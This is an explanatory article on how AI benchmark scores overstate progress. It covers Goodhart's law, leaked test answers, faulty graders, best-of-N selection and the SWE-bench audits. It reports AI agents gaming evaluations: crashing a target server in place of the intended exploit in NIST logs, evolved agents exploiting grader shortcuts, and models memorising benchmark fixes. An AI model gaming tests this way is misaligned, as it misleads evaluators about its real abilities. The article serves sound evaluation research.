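# The illusion of progress: when AI systems are optimised against the tests that measure them

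## How a score can rise faster than the ability it stands for

Researchers, companies and governments follow progress in artificial intelligence mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. If the top score rises from 60% to 80% in a year, people usually conclude that AI has become better at the subject tested, such as mathematics, programming or medicine, and often it has. But a system can also get better at the test while improving less, or not at all, at the subject, like a pupil who has seen the exam paper in advance. The phrase "illusion of progress" for this goes back to a 2006 paper by the statistician David Hand.

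### What a benchmark measures

GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths word problems, is a typical benchmark for large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to show how the parts of a benchmark fit together. The target ability, which is what GSM8K is meant to measure, is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to give short answers to the word problems. The metric, the rule that turns a system's outputs into a number, is "exact match", which counts an answer only if it agrees with the answer key.

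The grader decides whether each answer is correct. It can be a program, another AI model or a person. Of the 445 language-model benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% relied at least partly on exact matching, 17% on a language model acting as judge and 13% on human ratings. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their scores.

Nobody can observe mathematical reasoning directly, so evaluators use a score on a sample of possible questions to stand in for it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across the wider population of similar questions. A company that advertises a mathematics score has usually measured benchmark accuracy but wants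 readers to think of generalized accuracy.

A benchmark score and the ability it stands for can differ even before anyone tries to raise the score. Bean and colleagues give the example of benchmarks that reuse questions from exams taken without a calculator. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a good score does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

### Goodhart's law and its two routes

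In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). Keith Hoskin later rephrased the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The popular version, now called Goodhart's law, is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target.

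*Embedded Agency* lists four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, taken from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant. The "regressional" mechanism arises because the measure is imperfectly correlated with the ability. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but a team that drafts on height alone ends up with some tall players who are not very good. In the "extremal" mechanism, selecting harder still can push the measure into a range where the old correlation no longer exists. In the "causal" mechanism, the correlation comes from a common cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In the "adversarial" mechanism, someone may be manipulating the measure on purpose.

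In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the damage from over-optimising a measure depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such discrepancies are common enough, the candidate with the top score probably has one, and further optimisation can harm the goal. They call this the strong form of the law. In the weak form, over-optimising is useless but not harmful. Citing Goodhart's law against a particular benchmark therefore establishes little unless one also measures the discrepancy.

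In AI the pressure on a score arrives by two routes, which call for different remedies.

Developers' choices can raise a score faster than the ability it stands for. A team trains many versions of a model with different data and settings, and keeps what scores well on a benchmark. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls the result adaptive overfitting, in which information about the benchmark influences the team's decisions even if no model ever trains on a test question. Developers may also design the training itself with the tests in mind. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that people do this inadvertently because they want the numbers to look great at release. Patel commented that the real "reward hacking" is done by human researchers who are too focused on the evaluations.

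The term usually refers to the other route, in which training favours whatever scores well without anyone choosing it. Much of modern training automatically adjusts a model to raise a reward, which often comes from a second model that predicts which answers people will approve of. If that second model overrates long and confident answers, training will produce long and confident answers, including false ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* measured effects of this sort in 2022. It did not study active manipulation of the reward, because the models of the day were too weak for it, but it warned that stronger ones might be capable of it.

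Later models do find loopholes. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched the logs of NIST's own tests of agents (AI models that act over many steps with tools such as a code editor or a browser). In at least 4.8% of the logs from one internal security benchmark, the agent succeeded by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the particular flaw it was meant to exploit. It is unclear from the logs whether the agents had learned to do this in training or worked it out on the spot.

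Keeping test questions secret makes it considerably harder for developers to tailor a model to the test. It does much less to counter habits learned in training, because a model that has learned to give the answers a certain kind of grader scores highly will also do so on questions it has never seen.

### An accounting of the gain

Education researchers ran into the same problem decades earlier, when American school systems began to judge teachers by test results. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, define score inflation as a rise in scores larger than the improvement in pupils' mastery warrants. Besides cheating, they attribute it to reallocation, in which teachers move time from untested topics to tested ones, and coaching, in which they teach incidental features of the test. As an example of coaching, one preparation book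 advised pupils to memorise the ratios 3:4:5 and 5:12:13, since questions on Pythagoras' theorem nearly always have whole-number answers.

A similar breakdown works for AI. Call a rise in score, whatever its cause, the apparent gain. Then

apparent gain = R + L + F + E + C

where

- R is the real gain, the part that reflects more of the target ability;
- L is the gain from leaked answers, usually because test questions or solutions got into the training data (contamination);
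- F is the gain from fitting the test's format or its grader, the counterpart of coaching;
- E is the gain from exploiting the test environment, as with the crashed server;
- C is chance and selection, such as a lucky run or the best of several attempts.

Reallocation is hard to classify in this scheme. A developer who trains heavily on the topics a benchmark happens to cover produces a model that really is better at those topics. Whether the improvement belongs under R or F depends on how broadly one defines the target ability.

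The plus signs also make the terms look more separate than they are. A model can get credit for a question only once, so if it has memorised the answer, it gains nothing more by fooling the grader. Real ability also increases the other terms, because a better programmer is better at finding loopholes in a test environment.

Some terms can be negative and hide real gains. An answer key may contain errors, and a grader may reject a right answer because of its layout. About a fifth of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review require output in a structured data format such as JSON, which can itself cause errors. Poor prompts or a badly configured server can also keep a model from doing its best work, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that evaluators may then underestimate what the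 model can do.

### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer's old model scores 60% on a public test and its new model scores 80%. An outside group then writes a test of the same ability and difficulty and keeps it private. On the private test, the old model scores 60% and the new one scores 72%.

Using primes for the fresh test, the two gains are

public test: R + L + F + E + C = 20

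fresh test: R + F′ + E′ + C′ = 12

L is missing from the fresh test because its questions have not leaked. Subtracting one line from the other gives

L + (F − F′) + (E − E′) + (C − C′) = 8.

If chance played only a small part, 8 of the 20 points came from something specific to the public test. Leaked answers are an obvious possible cause, but a team that never saw them could produce the same gap by releasing whichever version scored highest on the public test.

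We can't safely call the other 12 points real either. If the fresh test has the same format and the same sort of grader, a model that has fitted the format keeps its advantage, F′ is as large as F, and the comparison cannot detect it. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) reported something similar in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, a study of a large American school district. They gave some third-graders a parallel form of the district's own mathematics test, with new questions in the old style, and the results matched to within a month of schooling. Other pupils took a test of the same content with different kinds of question and scored seven months lower, on a common scale that the researchers had established using two other districts.

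Chance may also have a sizeable effect. The simple standard error of a score is the standard deviation of the results on single questions divided by the square root of the number of questions. With 500 questions in each test, and treating the four scores as independent, the 95% interval around the 8-point gap is roughly 0 to 16 points. With 2,000 questions it is about 4 to 12. The true intervals would be narrower, because both models answer the same questions and some of the error cancels. Even so, a fresh test of a few hundred questions can be too small to show whether there is any gap to explain.

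A grader that wrongly rejects correct answers would make the improvement look smaller than it is. If the fresh test's grader rejects one correct answer in ten, the scores of 60 and 72 correspond to true scores of 66.7 and 80, so the real improvement is 13.3 points, not 12.

The example also assumes equal difficulty, which real evaluators can rarely guarantee. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 points lower on the new test. The researchers split the drop into three parts: adaptation to the old test, a difference between the two collections of images, and sampling error. With 10,000 new images, sampling error was about one point. They separated the other two parts by comparing many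 models from a decade of research. If developers had been fitting the old test, later models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Instead, each point gained on the original test went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

A lower score on a fresh test is weak evidence of inflation. A smaller gain on the fresh test than on the public one is better evidence. In the invented example, each point gained on the public test comes with only 0.6 of a point on the fresh test. Recht and colleagues looked for this pattern and did not find it. Their result offers little reassurance about language models, though, which train on huge collections of web text. As *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* points out, evaluators no longer know what a model saw before the test.

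### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who hear of a gap like the 8-point one may conclude that there was no progress, that the score overstated the progress, or that the test can no longer measure progress, and each of these claims needs different evidence.

"No progress" means that R is zero. Good evidence for this claim would be equal scores from the old and new models on a fresh test that is large enough to show a difference and has no faults that hide one. The invented numbers support the claim only if fitting the format accounts for all 12 points.

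Calling a gain "overstated" is a weaker claim, since the real gain may still be large. Koretz told Barker (2019), in *Can we trust the results of high-stakes tests?*, that several American studies had found gains on high-stakes tests three to six times as large as they should have been. Even at six times, a sixth of the measured gain is real. In the invented example, the gain on the public test is about 1.7 times the real gain, if the fresh test is right.

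Saying that an ability is "no longer measurable with this test" describes the test and leaves open how much the ability has changed. The description applies when the best systems all score near the ceiling, which is called saturation, or when so many answers have leaked that nobody can tell recall from skill. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) makes a broad claim of this type, that benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to the general abilities of language models. Part of the evidence is that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, got 65% of one benchmark's published physics questions right but only 26% of newly generated ones. This gap is a good reason to distrust the 65% score, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4's successors improved on it, which would require testing both on the new questions.

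It is hard to establish that there was no progress, even with good data. In the school district that Koretz and colleagues studied, the typical school's mathematics score on a test introduced in 1987 rose from 3.7 to 4.3 in three years, on a scale where 0.1 is a month of schooling. When the researchers brought back the district's old test in 1990, the typical score was 3.83, down from 4.25 in 1986. Teachers had presumably prepared their classes for the old test too while it counted. That would have inflated the 4.25, so part of the fall would reflect the end of that preparation rather than less learning. Without an old-test score from 1987, the comparison cannot show how much of the later rise on the new test was real.

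## Gains that come from chance, selection and weak comparisons

A new method can beat an old one on a benchmark because its score was lucky, because its developers reported the best of several attempts, or because nobody ran the old method properly. This can happen without leaked answers or a faulty grader, and statisticians were arguing about these problems well before large language models.

### Hand's argument and the replies to it

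Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, studied classification, which means sorting cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. Hand compared three error rates on each of ten randomly selected data sets. The first comes from putting every case in the largest class. The second comes from linear discriminant analysis, a 1936 method that separates the classes with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The third is the lowest Hand could find in the literature for any method. On the Segmentation data set the three rates were 76%, 8.3% and 1.4%, so the 1936 method achieved (76 − 8.3) / (76 − 1.4), or 91%, of the available improvement. Across the ten data sets this share ranged from 85% to 100%.

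Later refinements add less partly because the useful information overlaps. Suppose every predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome and with every other predictor. By Hand's formula, the first predictor explains 25% of the variation in the outcome, the second adds about 8 points and the third about 4, although all three are equally informative on their own.

Hand then argued that gains this small may disappear in use, because real problems contain uncertainties that the test ignores, such as changes in the population over time. Hand trained a linear classifier and a more complex decision tree on early customers in a British bank's personal loan records, then applied both to later customers. The tree did better at first, but its advantage faded at around the 40,000th customer. The loans ran for two years, so the bank would have had to wait about that long to learn how the early customers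 turned out, and by the time it could have used the tree, the advantage was nearly gone.

The costs of different errors are also uncertain. Most comparisons count every error equally, though a bank may lose far more from a bad loan than from refusing a good customer. Labels can also be wrong. If 5% of each class carries the other class's label, a case whose true odds are 10 to 1 will appear to have odds of about 6.6 to 1. This does no harm when the two kinds of error are equally serious, because the classifier then divides the classes at even odds, which the mislabelling doesn't change. When one kind is more serious, the classifier puts the dividing line in the wrong place.

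In *Comment*, a reply in the same journal, Friedman (2006) accepted nearly all of Hand's premises but rejected the conclusion. Friedman argued that early gains are bigger because the easiest improvements are made first, which doesn't make later gains unimportant. Friedman also pointed out that in Hand's own table, the old method made at least 45% more errors than the best one on more than half of the data sets, and nearly six times as many on Segmentation. If a system that reads postal codes makes twice as many errors, the post office pays twice as much to deal with misdirected mail. Friedman disagreed that older methods cope better with drift, since most modern ones have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data.

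Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, agreed with Hand that returns usually diminish, but found exceptions. On 15 standard data sets, one-question decision trees usually achieved most of the accuracy gain of two-question trees, but on four the second question raised accuracy by more than the first. Holte's main correction was that evaluators who don't know the misclassification costs or the ratio of the classes can still plot each classifier's expected cost for every combination of the two and see where one beats another. Not knowing the costs is therefore no reason to dismiss a small difference, though Holte knew of no such remedy for changes within a class.

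Replying to these comments in *Rejoinder*, Hand (2006) agreed that substantial advances had taken place and restated the claim more mildly, saying that the practical impact of those advances had been inflated. Hand accepted the postal example because handwriting probably changes slowly, but would not put much trust in a fall in the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01% where the population was changing fast.

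Friedman and Hand both described the same numbers correctly. Which description matters depends on how serious an error would be and how closely future cases will resemble the test. Hand showed across ten data sets that the later gains were a small share of the total. The evidence that drift cancels those gains is much more limited, since it comes from one bank's loans. Hand also expected further advances, probably from more powerful computers.

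### New methods against badly run old ones

The earlier accounting of gains did not allow for errors in the old system's score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old method would score 70 when properly tuned, but researchers run it carelessly and get 60. If their new method scores 72, they will report a gain of 12 points, 10 of which come from the careless run. Later papers that copy the figure of 60 will overstate their own gains by the same 10 points.

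Musgrave, Belongie and Lim found this pattern in metric learning (*A Metric Learning Reality Check*, 2020), which trains a network to place similar images close together. A search can then find pictures of the same product, for example. Most papers in the field proposed a new loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Many reported more than double the accuracy of the contrastive loss, a method from 2006.

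Much of the difference came from how researchers had tested the old methods. The low figures for the contrastive loss and another classic method seem to come partly from a 2016 paper whose code used only a small sample of the available image pairs. A batch of 32 images contains 496 pairs, of which that code would have used 16. Most later papers cited the figures without rerunning the old methods. Some papers also gave the new method a better starting network. On a data set of bird photographs, one common network found a correct match for 41% of images before any metric learning, and another did so for 51%.

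Musgrave and colleagues re-tested 13 loss functions, and one loss combined with a rule for choosing training examples, on three standard data sets. Every method used the same network and image processing. The researchers tuned each one automatically for 50 rounds, using only the half of the classes that was not in the test, and then averaged the results of ten training runs. The score below is the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class.

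| Data set | Before metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 51.1 | 68.1 | 67.7 |
| Cars | 46.9 | 81.8 | 85.5 |
| Online products | 50.7 | 73.1 | 76.2 |

So thirteen years of new loss functions had added between zero and about four points. The re-test shows that the papers credited the wrong component for their higher scores, which came partly from better networks. Because it held the network constant, the re-test doesn't show that image search as a whole stood still.

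Research on recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users, had a similar problem. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for the task. They could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. Keeping the original code, data and settings for those seven, they compared them with simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, and tried 35 settings for each simple method. Six of the seven neural methods failed to beat the simple ones consistently, and on one data set a neural method did worse than recommending the same most popular items to everyone.

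Two of the seven papers show how a new method can improve on an older one and still do worse than a simple alternative. On one data set, a neural method from 2015 found 5.4% of the relevant items within its first 50 suggestions, and one from 2018 found 7.7%. A simple method using the same kinds of information found 18%. The gain between the neural methods was real, but a reader who saw only those two would not have learned that both were poor choices for that task.

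Another method beat every simple competitor by a wide margin on the data its developers had published, but the split between training and test sets did not look random. When Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues split the data randomly themselves, the method did worse than all the competitors, and by most measures worse even than the popularity list. The seventh neural method was clearly better than the simple ones, but its advantage over a well-tuned linear model from 2011 on a large set of film ratings depended on the measure.

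The researchers called the result "phantom progress". Eleven of the 18 papers remain untested, so the findings don't show how many of the proposed methods were improvements. An overlapping team, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, reached much the same result in a larger study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (2019). It found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

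### The best of ten equal attempts

Another fault in most of the metric-learning papers was that they reported the highest accuracy from repeated checks on the test set during training. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, even if nothing has improved, and the size of this error can be calculated.

Suppose a developer has ten variants of a system that are all equally good, with a true score of μ. Each measured score is μ plus an error drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. Write the errors as s × Z₁, …, s × Z₁₀, where each Z has a standard deviation of 1. The best measured score is then

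μ + s × max(Z₁, …, Z₁₀).

The largest Z is below a value z only if all ten are, which happens with probability Φ(z)¹⁰, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single one is below z. Differentiating gives the density of the largest, 10 φ(z) Φ(z)⁹, where φ is the normal density. Its average is

∫ z × 10 φ(z) Φ(z)⁹ dz ≈ 1.54.

*The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found a scatter, s, of 4.1 points in typical single results on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks that an agent must carry out by typing commands into a computer. With that much scatter, the best of ten equally good variants will look, on average, 1.54 × 4.1 = 6.3 points better than it is. The excess is 2.3 points with two variants, 4.8 with five and 10.3 with a hundred.

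The calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Variants tested on the same questions tend to have similar errors, which shrinks the effect. A correlation of 0.5 between the errors would reduce the 6.3 points to about 4.5. If the variants differ in ability, part of the winner's lead is real. Testing the winner again gives an unbiased score, because the second test's errors had no influence on the choice. The same arithmetic applies when a company privately tests many variants of a model and publishes the best result.

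### How large a gain a test can detect

Zeng and colleagues studied "agent evolution", a kind of research in which this selection happens repeatedly. It leaves an AI model unchanged and aims to improve the material around it, such as its prompt, a file of written advice, notes from earlier tasks or the program that connects it to its tools. An AI model proposes a change, the agent attempts some tasks with it, and most methods keep the change if the score goes up. Papers often disagree about which methods work best. The researchers ran seven of them with six models on four benchmarks, for a total of 1,030 independent evolution runs and more than 2.1 million attempts at test tasks.

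They split the variance of a reported score into two parts:

variance of a score = σ² + τ².

Here σ² is evaluation noise, the variation between repeated tests of the same finished agent. Run-to-run variance, τ², arises because running the same method again produces a different agent, which may really be better or worse. To separate the two, the researchers ran each method 8 or 16 times and tested each resulting agent 8 or 16 times. The spread among repeated tests of one agent gives σ². The spread among the agents' average scores, minus the noise left in those averages, gives τ².

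Reported gains are small compared with this variation. Across 171 comparisons in nine papers on agent evolution, the new method led its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. None of the papers gave a measure of uncertainty, and only six of the 171 results were averages over more than one evolution run.

The number of runs N that each method needs before a test can reliably detect a true difference of Δ points is

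N ≥ 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) / Δ)² × (σ² + τ²).

The 2 is there because both methods' scores vary. The figure 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. On Terminal-Bench the typical total variance is 4.1², or 16.8, so for a margin of 3.4 points

N ≥ 2 × (2.80 / 3.4)² × 16.8 ≈ 23.

Each method would need about 23 complete runs, but common practice is one. A quarter of the published margins are 1.2 points or less, and a margin of 1.2 points would require 181 runs per method. Testing each agent many times removes most of σ² and can greatly reduce the number of complete runs needed, as the next table shows for a margin of 3.4 points. The last column gives the chance that the best of four methods scores highest when each is run once, compared with 25% for guessing.

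| Benchmark | Runs needed, one test each | Runs needed, many tests each | Single run finds the best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 5 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA (questions on US Treasury bulletins) | 10 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 19 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 23 | 3 | 33% |

### Why shortcuts stand out

Some papers on agent evolution report gains of 10 to 40 points, far too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on 12 benchmarks. An AI agent reviewed each evolved instruction and flagged those that might explain the improvement. The researchers checked these by hand, wrote the most likely one as a single rule, usually a sentence long, and added it to the unevolved agent. Across the 27 model-benchmark pairs with a reported gain above 3 points, this rule alone recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

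The gains could still be real despite that finding, since a single sentence can contain good advice. On a privacy benchmark, telling the model never to copy a user's personal details into an outside request recovered roughly the whole gain, and the researchers found no fault in the scoring. On eight of the other benchmarks, they found an evaluation shortcut, meaning a behaviour that the scoring rule rewards even though it doesn't demonstrate the target ability. When they fixed the scoring on those eight and graded the agents again, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

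The scores of GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, show what happened:

| Benchmark | Original scoring: before evolution | Before, plus one sentence | After evolution | Repaired scoring: before evolution | After evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 32.0 | 86.7 | 87.3 | 85.8 | 87.7 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 33.5 | 62.5 | 64.6 | 58.0 | 64.7 |
| HotpotQA (questions that need several articles) | 40.2 | 58.4 | 63.6 | 77.0 | 82.8 |

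The AIME grader rejected correct answers unless they were written as a bare whole number. The agent learned that format through evolution, but the model could already do the mathematics, and the original scoring had understated its ability by more than 50 points. The SpreadsheetBench grader did not recalculate formulas, so it read every cell that contained one as empty, and the agent learned to write in the computed values.

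The sentence did not always work. On a benchmark of research mathematics, 85 questions included the option that a stronger result than the other choices could be proved, and this option was correct every time. A plain instruction to choose it recovered at most about half of the gain from the evolved instructions, because the models often ignored the plain instruction. The evolved instructions repeated the advice and gave reasons, and the models followed them more often. Evolution did not improve results on the questions without that option.

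Some gains remained after the repair, including 5 to 8 points on HotpotQA, where the evolved agents found more of the articles they needed. On SpreadsheetBench, about 6 points remained, but in later runs with the repaired grader, the agents that kept a gain did so by avoiding functions the grader could not calculate. In ALFWorld, where the researchers found no shortcut, two methods gained 16 to 32 points with two of the models. The original agent was a weak baseline because it remembered only its last two steps. Changing that one setting produced a real gain of 29 points in one run.

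This kind of selection favours shortcuts because they help on many tasks at once. Suppose a method compares two versions of an agent by testing each once, and each score has a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The difference between the scores then has a standard deviation of about 5.8 points. A version that is truly better by 1 point will score higher only 57% of the time. That rises to 72% for a version that is better by 3.4 points, and to 99.9% for one that exploits a shortcut worth 17.6 points.

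SpreadsheetBench allowed a direct test of this explanation. Under the original grader, writing values instead of formulas raised scores by about 30 points, and all eight runs of one method with GPT-5.4 nano found it. Under the repaired grader, it still raised scores by about 6 points, or two or three of the 39 tasks used to judge changes, but only 2 of 12 newly evolved agents kept it.

On Terminal-Bench, the methods appeared to gain 7 to 9 points over successive rounds. When the researchers retested the same agents on the same tasks, eight times each, the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points, which showed that the earlier gains came from selecting scores that were high by chance.

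Useful changes were available, though. The researchers had an AI model write 100 files of advice and tested each one 16 times on ten new Terminal-Bench tasks. Attempts with the best file succeeded 57.5% of the time, against an average of 49.2%. The best-of-N effect may inflate that gap. The average for one file could have a standard error of up to 4 points, in which case the best of 100 equally good files could look 10 points better than it is. A fairer estimate compares the files with simulated files that are all equally good. On that basis, choosing the best file for each task gave a success rate 3.4 points higher than chance would produce. Other statistical assumptions give figures from 2.2 to 6.4 points, and at the low end the result is not clearly distinguishable from chance.

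In a separate set of 100 files, the usual ways of choosing between candidates did no better than chance. Choosing by a single test score picked the better of two files 49.7% of the time, and AI judges that read the full record of an attempt were no more accurate. More testing helped somewhat. When one method averaged 16 attempts at each task before accepting a change, which took 16 times as much testing, its mean final score rose from 61.4% to 64.4% and its best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%.

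The evidence about candidates comes only from Terminal-Bench, and the study covers only changes made around a fixed model. Training a new model can produce much larger differences. With the same unevolved agent program, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 72.4% on Terminal-Bench and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 54.0%. By the formula above, one run of each model is enough to detect that gap.

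## Leaked answers and faulty graders in the SWE-bench coding tests

Evaluators can test code by running it, which makes programming seem easy to grade. The SWE-bench coding benchmarks grade models this way, and scores on one version, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. In 2026 OpenAI audited Verified and a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, and found some faults that raise scores and others that lower them.

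### How a SWE-bench task works

The tasks come from GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. A user who finds a bug or wants a feature opens an "issue" there. To resolve the issue, a programmer submits a "pull request", a proposed set of changes, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. Many pull requests also add tests, short programs that check whether the new code behaves as intended.

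Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built SWE-bench from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each human fix, and dropped any pull request for which no test went from failing to passing. That left 2,294 tasks.

The model under test receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. It must produce a patch, which is a file of edits, without seeing the tests. The evaluator then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests:

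- fail-to-pass tests, which fail on the old code and pass with the human fix, check that the patch resolves the issue;
- pass-to-pass tests, which pass both before and after the human fix, check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

A patch counts as correct only if it passes every test in both sets. In 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks.

Programmers wrote these tests to check one particular fix and had no reason to allow for other solutions. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user complained that a function ignored one of its settings. The hidden test requires the function to issue a warning about that setting, in the exact words the programmers agreed on while discussing the fix. A model receives the complaint but not the discussion, so it has almost no chance of passing.

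To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each. It rejected any task in which at least one reviewer saw a serious problem, which ruled out 68.3% of them. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 of the remaining tasks. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, which explains some of the difference, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original benchmark had been understating what models could do.

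### Faulty tests in Verified

By February 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. OpenAI took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found material faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

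In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details of the human fix that a good solution doesn't need. One task is to make pylint, a tool for checking Python code, show the types of variables in its diagrams. The human fix included a new function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name but the task description never mentions. A working patch that names the function differently makes the tests crash before they check anything.

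In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, checking for things the description didn't ask for. One pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, fixed three issues with the same function. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed because of the other two. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark independently, had put the error rate at 5–10% on its page *SWE-bench Verified*, which now labels the benchmark "flawed". The true share could be higher than 16%, since OpenAI did not audit 362 of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI chose tasks that a model kept failing, so its audit was good at finding tests that reject correct code but likely to miss tests that accept wrong code.

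If the 82 tasks were impossible and the other 418 were sound, no model could score above 83.6%. The best score was already close to that limit. But some models were passing tasks that should have been nearly impossible.

### Probing for leaked answers

OpenAI first noticed this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 such tasks. One is from Django, a toolkit for building websites. The tests for that task require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name in about version 4.1. Django's release notes are public, so the model could have learned this without being trained on SWE-bench.

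Leaked answers help a model most when the task description leaves something out. If the description contains everything a programmer needs, a capable model can work out the fix, so remembering it adds little. On the pylint task, many solutions would work, but the grader accepts only those that use one particular name, and the only reliable way to know that name is to have seen the fix. A model may only need to remember the name rather than the whole patch.

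To look for leaks more widely, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models: GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each Verified task, GPT-5 received the description, the human fix and the tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out any details the other model had memorised, and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much task-specific information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed the answer.

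All three models had memorised some tasks in detail. Given a fragment of one description, GPT-5.2 produced the exact condition that the human fix had added to Django's login code. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced, word for word, a comment from the lines another fix had changed. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash gave details of the task's description and fix.

These examples establish that all three models had been trained on some of the tasks or fixes, but not how much this raised their scores, because OpenAI published neither the share of tasks that leaked nor a comparison of scores on leaked and unleaked tasks. OpenAI's conclusion that gains on Verified no longer reflect meaningful improvement in real software work goes further than this evidence. The 31 tasks that GPT-5.2 unexpectedly solved are 6.2% of the benchmark, and the best score had risen by about that many percentage points in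 six months. Leaks could explain that whole rise, but only if the earlier models had learned much less about the same tasks.

Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorisation on scores, according to *SWE-bench*, a page of notes on the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model. A Claude model estimated the probability that each patch came from memory. It gave weight to copied code and distinctive comments, and discounted similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every task flagged for any of the models and compared the scores again, using a range of cut-offs. Mythos Preview kept its lead at every cut-off, which is good evidence that verbatim copying doesn't account for the lead. The method would probably miss a model that remembered only a name like `edit_only` and wrote the rest itself.

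In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues looked for leaks by comparing models' performance on tasks from before that year with their performance on later ones. Most models did about equally well on both. But even when told which files to edit, no model solved more than 5% of either group, so the comparison could hardly have revealed much.

### The move to SWE-Bench Pro

After its February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified. It cited GDPval, its own test with privately written tasks, as an example of a better approach. Until more such tests existed, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

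Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI designed *SWE-Bench Pro* with both leaks and strict tests in mind. To discourage leaks, they took its 731 public tasks from projects with "copyleft" licences, whose conditions on reuse they expected to deter AI companies from training on the code. They also bought private code from startups for another 276 tasks and kept a further 858 tasks secret. Models scored lower on the startup code, but that code may simply be harder to work with.

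People added a list of requirements to each task description and, where necessary, the names that the tests expect, so that the tests would reject fewer correct patches. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to tests that reject valid solutions, but the extra detail probably also made the tasks easier.

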